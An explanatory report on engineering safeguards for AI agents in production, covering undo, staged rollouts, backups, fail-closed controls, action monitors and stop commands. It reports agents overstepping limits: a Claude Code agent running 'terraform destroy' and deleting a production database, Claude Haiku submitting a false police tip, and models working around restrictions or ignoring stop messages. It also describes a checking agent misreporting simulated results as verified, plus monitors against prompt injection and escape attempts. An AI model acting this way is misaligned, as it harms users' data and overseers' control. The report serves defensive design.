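Agents that kept repairing their work without rewinding stopped improving earliest, which supports the finding from STRATUS that a damaged starting point makes later attempts harder. But AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the project folder. It doesn't repeat outside actions taken before the rewind point, because it restores their results from a log. Outside actions taken after that point remain in effect, and the agent may repeat them when it tries again.

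### Whether agents notice and correct their errors

AgentRewind helps only if the agent detects that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined this in their November 2026 study of 95 failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were simulated and still reported the result as verified.

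An agent or tool responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. No response fully removed the error, although four removed part of it. This makes recovery look less effective than it is, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any run in which an agent removed an error and then succeeded.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after a restore unless the fault was also corrected. Errors began early, typically 18% of the way through a run, and took most of the run to surface, so a harness that keeps only the last few saved states may not have one from before the error.

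A Claude model did the annotation, and no person checked a sample of its records. For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues could compare its judgement of where the error began with a human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of these runs, though they measured slightly different things. The estimate of 35 is also a judgement, since nobody restored the agents and ran them again. No run changed an outside system, so the study is about correcting an agent's beliefs and plans and provides no evidence on undoing real effects.

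Agents are also poor at undoing changes themselves. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard into an erroneous state and tested whether they could return to an earlier one. A recovery counted as successful only if the screen matched that earlier state and the remaining steps of a known solution still worked. The second condition matters because a settings file can change without any sign on the screen.

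Agents rarely tried to go back on their own, and the strongest openly available model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Telling agents to restore a particular state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best agent remained unreliable. With this kind of recovery added to complete tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. Each setting was run only twice, so these differences could be due to chance.

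Bang and colleagues conclude that it is worth making models better at recovery. For production, the results support using undo code that engineers have written and tested, and letting the agent do no more than request it, as STRATUS does.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it.

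### Does undo make approval unnecessary?

For many actions, such as filling the 400 batches, asking permission first wastes a person's time because the team can undo any mistake. This reasoning applies only when the team can undo every effect, someone notices the error in time, the undo works, and nobody has relied on the result.

These assumptions have to be very reliable when the possible loss is large. Let u be the chance that all four hold, and k the cost of undoing the action. Using the earlier symbols, where p is the chance that an action is wrong and L is the loss if nobody can undo it, the expected loss without approval is

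p × [(1 − u) × L + u × k]

Suppose wrongly dropping the old column would cost $500,000 if it couldn't be undone and $2,000 if it could. If one such request in 500 is wrong and u, the chance that the undo works, is 90%, the expected loss is about $104 per request, compared with $1,000 without any undo. Asking a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors would still prevent another $14 of expected loss and would cost $5. Asking stops being worthwhile only when u exceeds about 97%, or 99.4% if the reviewer catches half of all errors. For u to reach 97%, each of the four assumptions must hold more than 99% of the time, given that the others do.

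The systems built around undo account for irreversible effects. STRATUS and Planarian refuse actions they can't undo, and Cordon holds outward effects until they pass its checks. If the work requires an irreversible action, someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

It can be hard to notice the error in time to undo it. An automatic check that used the same faulty formula would report that `total` and `total_cents` agree. The accountants might not discover the missing cents until they close the month's books, three weeks after the agent dropped the old column. By then the team may have deleted its copy. Alarms can shorten the delay, but only for faults that affect something they measure.

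The team can wait until the accounts are closed before asking to drop the column. Its forty million eight-byte numbers take up about 320 megabytes, so keeping them for another month costs almost nothing. If the accountants find the fault, the agent can refill the new column overnight.

A documented undo procedure may fail when someone needs it. PocketOS had backups, but the deletion erased the ones on the same volume. A test restore is better evidence that data can be recovered than a successful backup message, and the team should repeat the test if the table's structure changes.

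Even a perfect restore of the database doesn't reverse what people have done with the data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in systems where one part of a workflow fails after others have used its output. Running the whole task again is safe but wasteful. Restoring only the failed part is quicker, but it can leave later work based on results that no longer exist. If the finance team has filed a report using the wrong totals, restoring `total` corrects the table but not the report. The team needs a record of which programs and people used the new column to know what else to correct.

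The email adds as many as 12,000 people to that list. Some customers may change their own spreadsheets or programs to accept amounts in cents, and putting the old column back would then break them. The team should send the email only when it no longer expects to reverse the migration.

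## Gradual rollout, automatic reversal and backups

A mistake is easier to undo when it has reached only a small part of production. In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small part first and extends it only while measurements stay within acceptable limits. Engineers developed this method for releasing new software versions, but it also suits many changes that agents make to data.

### How Amazon releases a change

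Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, described the company's practice in a June 2020 article that AWS (2021) later submitted to a US government agency. A colleague reviews each change before release. After that, software tests the change, installs it and monitors the results, usually without anyone watching. A typical release goes through these steps:

1. The software installs the new version on "one box", a single machine or similar small unit that handles at most 10% of the requests in one geographic region.
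2. It waits at least an hour.
3. It replaces the old version on the region's other machines, at most a third of them at a time, and waits at least 12 hours.
4. It does the same in a second region, then in three regions at once, then in up to 12, and finally in the rest. It waits at least two to four hours between these waves.

The first region has few customers, which limits the harm from a bad version. The second has many, so customers there are likely to use every part of the new code. The whole release takes four or five working days.

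Throughout, the software monitors an alarm that combines measurements such as failed requests, slow replies and memory use. If it goes off, the software reinstalls the previous version. The alarm also alerts the engineer on duty, who often finds the reversal already under way.

The one box also needs its own alarm. If it handles 10% of requests and its error rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, the rate for the whole region rises only to 0.39%, which would not set off an alarm with a threshold of 1%.

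People may still have to step in after an automatic reversal, so Amazon avoids starting releases at night, at weekends and on holidays. Many teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons. The software holds back new releases while an alarm is active, because another change could worsen an existing problem.

### What a small stage can detect

Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail, and a new version raises this to 0.3%. The team sends 1% of its traffic to the new version. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good version and a 10% risk of accepting this bad one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, gives the number of requests needed:

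N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, p₁ is the higher one, and 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and 10% risks. For p₀ = 0.1% and p₁ = 0.3%, N is about 3,730. Because errors come in whole numbers, a correction adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 500, for a total of about 4,230.

In 4,230 requests, a good version would produce about four errors and the bad one about 13. If the team rejects any version that produces nine or more errors, it will reject a good version about 3% of the time and accept the bad one about 11% of the time.

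A service that handles 100 requests a second would send one a second to a 1% stage, so the test would take 70 minutes. Smaller increases take much longer to detect:

| Error rate of the new version | Requests needed | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,520 | 25 minutes |
| 0.3% | 4,230 | 70 minutes |
| 0.2% | 12,900 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.11% | 900,000 | 10 days |

This is why Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the first stage, often called a canary, as a test for severe failures such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Later stages have enough traffic to reveal subtler problems.

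A shop with ten requests a second would need almost 12 hours to test a 1% stage, but only 70 minutes to test a 10% stage. Both stages would expose the same number of requests to the fault, but a version that failed completely would hurt ten times as many customers at 10% before the alarm went off.

Amazon also requires a minimum amount of use before a release continues, for example 100 requests to a particular function. This makes it likely that the new code has run, but gives little information about its error rate. A version that fails on 0.3% of requests has a 74% chance of handling 100 requests without an error.

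The calculation assumes that the normal error rate stays at 0.1%, but real rates vary with the time of day and the amount of traffic. To account for this, Meta compares machines that have the change with similar machines that don't (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*). A surge in traffic then affects both groups and doesn't look like a fault in the new version.

The calculation also assumes that the team checks the result only once. An alarm that checks every minute has many chances to go off by accident. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes the statistical tests Netflix uses for continuous monitoring, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm fixed no matter how often the software checks.

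False alarms delay releases and, like routine approval prompts, make engineers more likely to ignore later ones. Meta reduced the false-positive rate of its checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. One useful tool runs a proposed check on 30 days of past data, so the check's owner can see which real faults it would have caught and how often it would have interrupted a good release. KL and colleagues don't report how many faulty releases the checks miss, so the improvement is stronger evidence of fewer false alarms than of safer releases.

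### Errors that alarms miss

Some faults develop too slowly to show up right after a release. A program that fails to release memory may run normally for a day and then crash. Amazon's waiting periods are meant to catch faults like this, but a fault in a month-end report could easily go unnoticed throughout a rollout of four or five days.

Other faults don't set off an alarm on failed requests. If a shop's program stops sending order confirmations, for example, every request may still succeed, so the team also needs to measure whether expected events happen, such as one confirmation for each order. The damage may also appear in a system that the team doesn't monitor, so Meta runs the checks of closely connected services as well as those of the service that changed.

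The hardest faults to detect produce wrong results without causing any failures. Suppose the migration agent's formula makes 5% of the 40 million order totals one cent too low. No request fails, and the errors add up to $20,000. If the average order is $50, that is 0.001% of the total, too small to notice on a graph of daily sales. An exact comparison with independently calculated values would find the error immediately. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* describes a similar problem with releasing AI models, where automatic reversal depends on a measure of quality that teams often don't have.

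 The system in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) fills the gap by predicting a model's performance and tracking business results.

Estimates of how much alarms can catch are rough. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2024), a set of slides about an earlier study, reports that 70% of upgrade failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley write that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. This is a worthwhile reduction, but most incidents still require other controls.

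### Why going back can fail

Reinstalling the old version of a program doesn't change the data that the new version has already written. For example, if the new version starts compressing files before saving them, the old version can't read those files after a rollback. According to AWS, changes to how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason a release can't be rolled back.

Such changes can look trivial. In one of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a heartbeat every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. A new version sends one every ten seconds. During a staged rollout, servers still running the old version time out waiting for heartbeats from the updated ones and disconnect them.

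The solution is to split the change into two releases. AWS uses the example of a service that is moving from XML to JSON, two text formats for data:

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can the team go back one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original | XML | XML | |
| 2, prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| 3, activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because version 2 can read JSON |

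The team can no longer return to version 1 after version 3 starts writing, so Amazon usually waits a few days between releasing version 2 and version 3. Engineers also confirm that every server has version 2 before they release version 3, because some installation tools report success once a minimum number of servers have updated. Version 3 has to keep reading XML until the team has converted all the old data.

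Amazon also tests rolling back. Engineers install the new version on half the servers in a test system, then on all of them, and then reverse the process. The test needs several servers. Amazon once missed a fault because its test system had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

### Knight Capital

In August 2012, a reversal worsened one of the most expensive software failures in finance. It happened at Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in listed US shares. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

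On 27 July, Knight began installing new code in stages on eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The new code replaced Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. It also reused the yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

The trading programme that needed the new code opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

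While engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This restored the old code, but orders kept arriving with the flag in its new meaning, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. This is the same fault as an old program that can't read new data, except that Power Peg could read the flag and acted on it. Knight could have avoided it by removing Power Peg from all eight servers and confirming the removal before any order used the flag, or by choosing a new flag.

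Installing the code over several days gave little protection because the trading programme hadn't opened yet. A rollout stage is useful only if the changed system handles real work during it. Knight could instead have sent a few flagged orders through one server on the first morning and compared the resulting trades with the orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but no one acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the servers would have exposed the fault quickly.

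### Backups as a last resort

When neither reverting to the old program nor running an undo step can recover lost data, the team needs a backup. The backup has to survive whatever destroyed the original, so it belongs in separate storage that the agent and its harness have no credentials to access. The program that makes the backups should be able to add new copies but not delete old ones.

Delayed deletion keeps data for a fixed period after someone deletes it. The period has to be longer than the time people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, a 48-hour delay has already run out.

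Deletion protection blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the protection off. It works well against accidents, but an agent whose credential can change the setting may turn it off to complete a deletion. Permission to change the setting should therefore also belong to a different credential.

A nightly backup can be almost a day out of date. Point-in-time recovery closes most of this gap by continuously saving the log in which the database records every change. To recover, the service restores an earlier full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment. Suppose someone wrongly drops the old column at 2:05 p.m. The team can recreate the database as it was at 2:04 p.m. alongside the live one and copy the column back, without losing any orders the shop has received since.

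Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise restoring a backup and to record how long the restore took and how old the copy was. The team can use the restore time to estimate how long an outage could last, and the copy's age to estimate how much recent work they could lose.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data course provider DataTalks.Club, described losing its database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up another website. He had added it to the course platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

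Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the systems it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of systems.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. It then output a message that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical, so he didn't intervene. The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups.

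Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened only after the correct file was back. The job required deleting a few items, but the agent used a command that deletes everything in the state file.

AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. To get faster help, he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

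Grigorev then moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Agents may no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

He also automated a daily restore test. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m. An hour later, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database but keeps it until the next day's copy is ready, so he has a recent copy that has passed a basic check and could go into service. But this count wouldn't reveal missing data in other tables or wrong values in any table. Comparing row counts for every table and checking some recent records would make the test stronger.

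### What Railway changed

At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's 48-hour delay didn't cover deletions made through its API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reports losing a volume through the API on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. So the company knew how the API behaved, but it changed the design only after the much more public PocketOS case.

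Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the longer protection on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups and plans to make it clearer what access each token grants. On 15 May, Railway (2026) released a test version of point-in-time recovery. It restores data to a new database, so a mistaken restore can't overwrite the live one.

These changes don't replace a separate copy. Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies stored elsewhere survive if the volume or project is deleted.

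### Staging the migration

The migration agent already works in batches, but batches become stages only if something checks the results before the next group starts. The team could divide the 400 batches as follows:

| Stage | Batches | Rows filled by the end | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | One hour |
| 2 | 39 | 4 million | Until the next morning, after the nightly reports have run |
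| 3 | 160 | 20 million | One hour |
| 4 | 200 | 40 million | |

Filling the column still takes ten hours, but the waits spread it over two working days, when engineers are available. In the earlier example, an engineer found the faulty formula after 100 batches, which took two and a half hours to redo. A check after the first batch would have reduced the repair to 90 seconds.

The first batch should contain a mixture of orders. If the engineer fixes the formula by adding half a cent before dropping the fraction, an order for $19.99 correctly becomes 1,999 cents, but a refund recorded as −$19.99 becomes −1,998. If the shop started recording refunds this way only last year, a batch of its oldest orders would miss this error. The harness should also calculate the expected values without using the agent's formula.

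The alarm should cover failed orders and slow pages as well as wrong values, since filling rows puts extra load on the database. If it goes off, the harness should pause the agent and leave the filled rows alone, because no other program uses the new column yet and emptying it would add more load.

Automatic reversal becomes useful when the company's programs start reading `total_cents`. For the first few days, they should keep writing both columns. If the new version has problems, the team can return to the old one because every order will still have a value in `total`. Once the programs stop writing `total`, going back to a version that needs it is no longer safe.

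Dropping the old column affects all 40 million rows at once, so the team can't do it in stages, but they can rename the column first and wait a week. Any forgotten program that still uses `total` will fail and set off an alarm, and the team can fix this quickly by restoring the name.

The mailing can start with 120 of the 12,000 customers. If the email has a fault that affects 1% of recipients, such as a broken link for one type of account, there is a 70% chance that at least one person in the first group will get a faulty copy. The team will learn of the fault only if a recipient complains or the team checks the links itself, so the team should wait at least a day before sending the rest.

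## What a workflow should do when a control fails

The migration agent's controls can break like any other software. The model that reviews its commands may be unreachable, the chat service that carries approval requests may be down, or the program that counts failed orders may have crashed an hour ago without anyone noticing. Someone has to decide in advance what the harness will do in these cases, because a control may fail at 2 a.m., when nobody may be available to decide.

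When a control breaks or gets no answer, it fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action through. In a power cut, for example, a bank's electric locks should keep the vault shut but release the fire exits. A workflow can also continue with only the actions that don't need the missing control. If the reviewing model is unreachable, the harness could keep running the exact command the team has already allowed for filling batches, and hold everything else.

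Whether a workflow should block an action or let it proceed when nobody can review it depends on the action. Dropping the old column without review has an expected cost of $1,000 (a 1-in-500 chance of losing $500,000), while blocking it only delays the change and uses some disk space, so the workflow should block it. The workflow should restart a crashed web server even without review, because a mistaken restart might cost $50, while the shop loses $10,000 for every hour it is down.

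Failing closed stops workflows more often as a team adds controls. In Tallam's design, an action runs only if every layer it touches confirms it, with up to four layers involved: network, identity, device and data. If each layer works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of the four is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single layer. A migration can easily tolerate that much downtime, but a payment service might need a spare for each control.

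### Refusing whatever nobody has permitted

Refusing access by default is a principle from computer security. A system lists what each user may do and refuses everything else, instead of listing what is forbidden and allowing the rest. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles in a 1975 paper and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier (passage reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

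Saltzer and Schroeder argue that it is safer for a system to refuse whatever isn't explicitly permitted, because someone will overlook something in a large system, and a mistaken refusal is easier to notice. If an administrator leaves something off a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate user, who soon complains. An omission from a list of prohibitions lets the system allow something it should refuse, and nobody may notice in normal use.

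A list of prohibitions can miss a harmful action, as an incident at Anthropic in July 2026 shows. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model used a form on a Philadelphia police website to send a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

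Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives. But Anthropic had no control over that. A web tool that could read any page but submit forms only to sites on an approved list would have blocked the tip, even if nobody had thought of police websites.

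Saltzer and Schroeder considered a mistaken refusal safe because someone would quickly detect it. This reasoning works well for access to stored files, where a refusal usually just delays a user, but less well when people depend on the action, as they do when an agent is repairing a broken service.

### When stopping is safe

Applied to a workflow that is already running, the principle becomes "when in doubt, stop". This rule assumes that the stop takes effect, that it leaves the workflow in a safe state, and that losing the service harms nobody. A safe state is one in which a stopped workflow can be left without harm growing.

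Suppose the migration stops after batch 200, when only half of the 40 million orders have a value in `total_cents`. The old column is complete and customers can still place orders, so the team could leave the table like this for a month. But if the finance team has already switched its monthly report to `total_cents`, the report will omit millions of orders. Whether a stopped workflow is safe therefore depends on what other programs are doing, and the team has to prevent them from relying on the new column until it is full.

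Stopping in the middle of batch 200 is worse, because if the harness only pauses the agent, the database transaction may stay open, which would prevent customers from changing any order the batch has locked. The harness has to cancel the batch as well as pause the agent.

A repair agent working during an outage is a harder case. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Venkata, an engineer who has written about such agents, warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. That is a good reason to stop the agent when its reviewer fails. But suppose the agent is moving the shop to a standby database, and has shut down the old one but not yet started the new one. Stopping then leaves the shop with no database, so the first two assumptions both fail.

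The harness should either complete or reverse the move before it stops the agent and calls an engineer. If the shop is still down and the engineer needs 20 minutes to take over, waiting costs about $3,300. If there is a 1% chance that the unreviewed agent would delete data worth $500,000 in that time, letting it continue freely has an expected cost of $5,000. It is probably best to let the agent restart programs and add servers while the engineer takes over, but not delete anything.

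Even reversible repairs need a limit. If an agent restarts a server every five minutes and each restart takes two minutes, the server is down 40% of the time.

After a failure, a system may have to keep operating to reach a safe state. Suppose a driverless car's main camera fails on a motorway. If the car brakes to a halt in its lane, the cars behind may hit it. The safe state is on the hard shoulder, and the car has to drive there, so it needs other sensors that work without the camera. On a city street, a stopped car may block an ambulance. If every car in a fleet stops when it loses its network connection, one network fault could block streets across the city.

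Workflows need a similar reserve. The harness shouldn't start a batch unless it has enough budget to finish before the deadline and before the credential expires. It should also set aside some money and time for cleanup.

### Designing the stopping points

The simplest way to make a long job safe to stop is to divide it into short steps that each end in a safe state. For the migration, the harness should put each batch in its own transaction, along with a record that the batch is complete. If the machine crashes during batch 200, the database discards that batch's rows and its completion record, and the harness restarts from batch 200.

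If the progress record is stored separately from the orders, the harness can crash after updating one but before updating the other. If it writes "batch 200 complete" first and then crashes, it will skip the batch when it restarts, leaving 100,000 orders with no value in the new column. If it fills the rows first and crashes before writing the record, it will repeat the batch, which is harmless because filling a batch is idempotent. A team that can't put both writes in one transaction should therefore write the record last.

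Smaller batches make a workflow quicker to stop. An engineer who lets the current batch finish first may wait up to 90 seconds with batches of 100,000 rows, but only about nine seconds with batches of 10,000. The smaller size means running 4,000 batches, each with a little overhead.

The other steps of the migration differ in how long the team can leave them:

| Where the migration stops | Can the team leave it there? | What the harness should do |
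|---|---|---|
| After adding the new column | Yes | Stop |
| Between two batches | Yes, while no other program relies on `total_cents` | Stop |
| During a batch | No, because some orders are locked | Cancel or finish the batch, then stop |
| After dropping the old column, before the emails | Not for long, if the data that customers download is now in cents | Stop and alert a person the same day |
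| Partway through the mailing | For a day or so | Hold the remaining emails and keep the list of those sent |

The fourth row is easy to miss because the database has no errors. A customer whose spreadsheet expects dollars will read an order for $19.99 as $1,999, and more customers will make this mistake each day the email is late. If the team can't be sure the emails will go out soon after the customers' data changes, it should send them before the change.

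### Defaults that need no decision

Some protections work even if nobody notices a problem or chooses a response. The most useful is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Each program has only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage from any mistake, including kinds nobody has foreseen.

Permissions tend to grow when one agent gives work to another. Tallam's design lets an agent do only what every person and agent in the chain has unexpired permission to do. Suppose an engineer may change any table, a planning agent may change only the orders table, and a second agent may fill only `total_cents` in any table. The second agent can then fill only `total_cents` in the orders table.

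Credentials should also be short-lived. The harness could give the migration agent a database credential that lasts ten minutes and renew it after each successful batch. If the harness crashes or the team loses contact with it, the agent's access ends without anyone having to act. Many databases check a credential only when a program connects, so the harness should open a new connection for each batch. However, an outage of the service that issues the credentials would stop every agent within ten minutes.

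Access to production should be off until a particular task needs it. The agent's ordinary credential should work only in staging, and the harness should add production access for a named task and a fixed period. Similarly, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in until the user lists other trusted systems, according to Anthropic. After the Philadelphia incident and others like it, the company applied the same idea to its internal evaluations by cutting off live web access, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

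Limits on spending and deletion catch actions that are permitted individually but harmful in quantity. The migration never needs to delete a row, so its deletion limit should be zero. An agent that clears old log files might be allowed to delete five gigabytes a night. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because 20 agents with a limit of 1,000 files each can delete 20,000. It should also fail closed, so that the harness refuses a deletion when it can't read the current count.

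### Treating "unknown" as a separate verdict

A program that checks actions often lacks the information to judge whether an action is safe. If it can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", its designer has to choose one of those answers for the cases it can't judge, and the people who rely on it can't tell those cases from the ones it did judge.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's risky actions before they run and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It records the agent's tool calls and their effects without using the agent's own account of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor treats the file as if it may contain material from every input used to create it. If the record is too incomplete to assess an action, the monitor returns "unknown". Otherwise, it predicts the action's effect and compares it with the user's restrictions.

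In tests of the monitor, two small language models acted as agents. Each attempted 120 tasks in which an attacker had planted malicious content and 120 harmless tasks. The harness blocked both violations and unknowns without involving a person.

| Agent | Monitor | Attacked tasks with an unsafe effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 (43.3%) | 104 (86.7%) |
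| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 (5.0%) | 100 (83.3%) |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 (48.3%) | 110 (91.7%) |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 (5.8%) | 106 (88.3%) |

For each agent, the monitor prevented about 50 unsafe effects but also caused four harmless tasks to fail. The check took a median of 24 milliseconds and made no further calls to a language model. The results depend on the monitor receiving full records from every tool, which many real tools don't provide.

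When the researchers withheld some of the records, unsafe effects for the first agent rose only from six to eight, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. The missing information therefore mostly led to lost work, as it should when a control fails closed. An attack on the monitor doubled the unsafe effects from six to 12. The attacked tasks were repeats of only 24 basic scenarios, so the percentages are less certain than 120 runs would suggest.

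Hossain and colleagues suggest sending actions the monitor labels "unknown" to a person instead of blocking them. This would let some harmless work continue, but it could also produce many review requests. In a separate test, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. If one action in 500 were dangerous and these rates held, 10,000 actions would produce about 167 unknowns, one of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees 166 harmless requests for every dangerous one is likely to miss the dangerous one.

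It would be better to find out which records are missing and supply them, and to ask a person only when the possible loss is large. For the migration, the harness can hold an unknown action until morning.

### A stop command outside the model

An agent may keep going after a control blocks one of its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes such actions by Claude models, some of which involved US government websites. In most cases, a model that couldn't complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". In some cases, the model found another way to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

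Telling the agent to stop may not work either, as Summer Yue found when her OpenClaw agent ignored her messages. A stop command has to act on the software and permissions around the model. For the migration agent, it could do the following:

1. Mark the workflow as stopped, in a place that the harness checks before every tool call and every restart.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. End the agent's processes, any other agents it has started, and their open database connections.
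4. Cancel queued work, including unsent emails, scheduled retries and unused approvals.
5. Check the orders table and the mail service to confirm that nothing is still changing.

The order matters because workflows have features that help them recover from crashes. If an engineer ends the agent's process first, its heartbeat stops, and the harness may treat the missing heartbeat as a crash and start a new copy of the agent.

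No single step is enough to stop an agent's work. In PostgreSQL, blocking an account from logging in doesn't close its open connections. Ending the agent's process may not interrupt a command the database has already started, and a mail service can keep sending queued emails after the agent has stopped. Some harnesses also remember which actions they have allowed so they can skip later checks. They need to discard those remembered results when someone revokes a permission, a problem Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about.

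The stop command should keep the separate credential for running compensations active, because the team may need it to repair what the agent has done. Anyone on the team should be able to stop the migration without permission, preferably from a phone, since a mistaken stop between batches only delays the work. Restarting it should require approval because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm.

A stop command also has to take effect before much damage is done. If the mail service sends 50 emails a second, all 12,000 will go out in four minutes, and 3,000 will go out before a one-minute stop takes effect. Limiting the service to one email a second would make the mailing last three hours and 20 minutes, but only 60 emails would go out before the same stop took effect. No stop command would have helped PocketOS once the deletion request had gone through.

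An automatic stop can act before a person notices the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the model from trying another route. The classifier can still miss an attempt. A false alarm also ends the whole task instead of requiring a single retry, so this response suits serious violations better than routine refusals.

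### Failing the controls on purpose

A fault in a safe default can stay hidden for years, because the default takes effect only when something else breaks. Suppose a programmer writes a harness that initially sets the verdict to "allowed" and changes it if the monitor replies "violation". This works in every ordinary test. But if the monitor crashes without replying, the verdict remains "allowed", so the control fails open when the team believes it will fail closed.

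The way to find such faults is to break each control deliberately and compare the result with what the team expected. For the migration, the drills could include these:

| What the team breaks | How | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The approver | Nobody answers the request to drop the column, and someone approves it ten minutes after it expires | The column stays, and the late approval has no effect |
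| The monitor | The team shuts it down, makes it hang, makes it return nonsense, and then hides some of its records | The harness holds every action that needs review and alerts a person |
| The network, during a batch | The team cuts the connection to the database halfway through | The database discards the batch, and the harness later repeats it |
| The network, after a batch | The team cuts the connection after the database has saved the batch but before it replies | The harness finds the completion record and moves on to the next batch |
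| The stop command | The team uses it while the company's usual login system is down | The rows and the count of sent emails stop changing within the time limit |

The monitor needs separate drills for a crash, a long silence and an unreadable answer because different parts of the harness's code often handle them. The stop command needs a drill with other systems down because engineers can't use it if an outage prevents them from logging in.

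The team should run these drills in staging first. Some faults appear only in production, where credentials and network rules differ, so the team should repeat the most important drills there during working hours. The production drills can use a decoy table that no program needs, with an engineer ready to step in.

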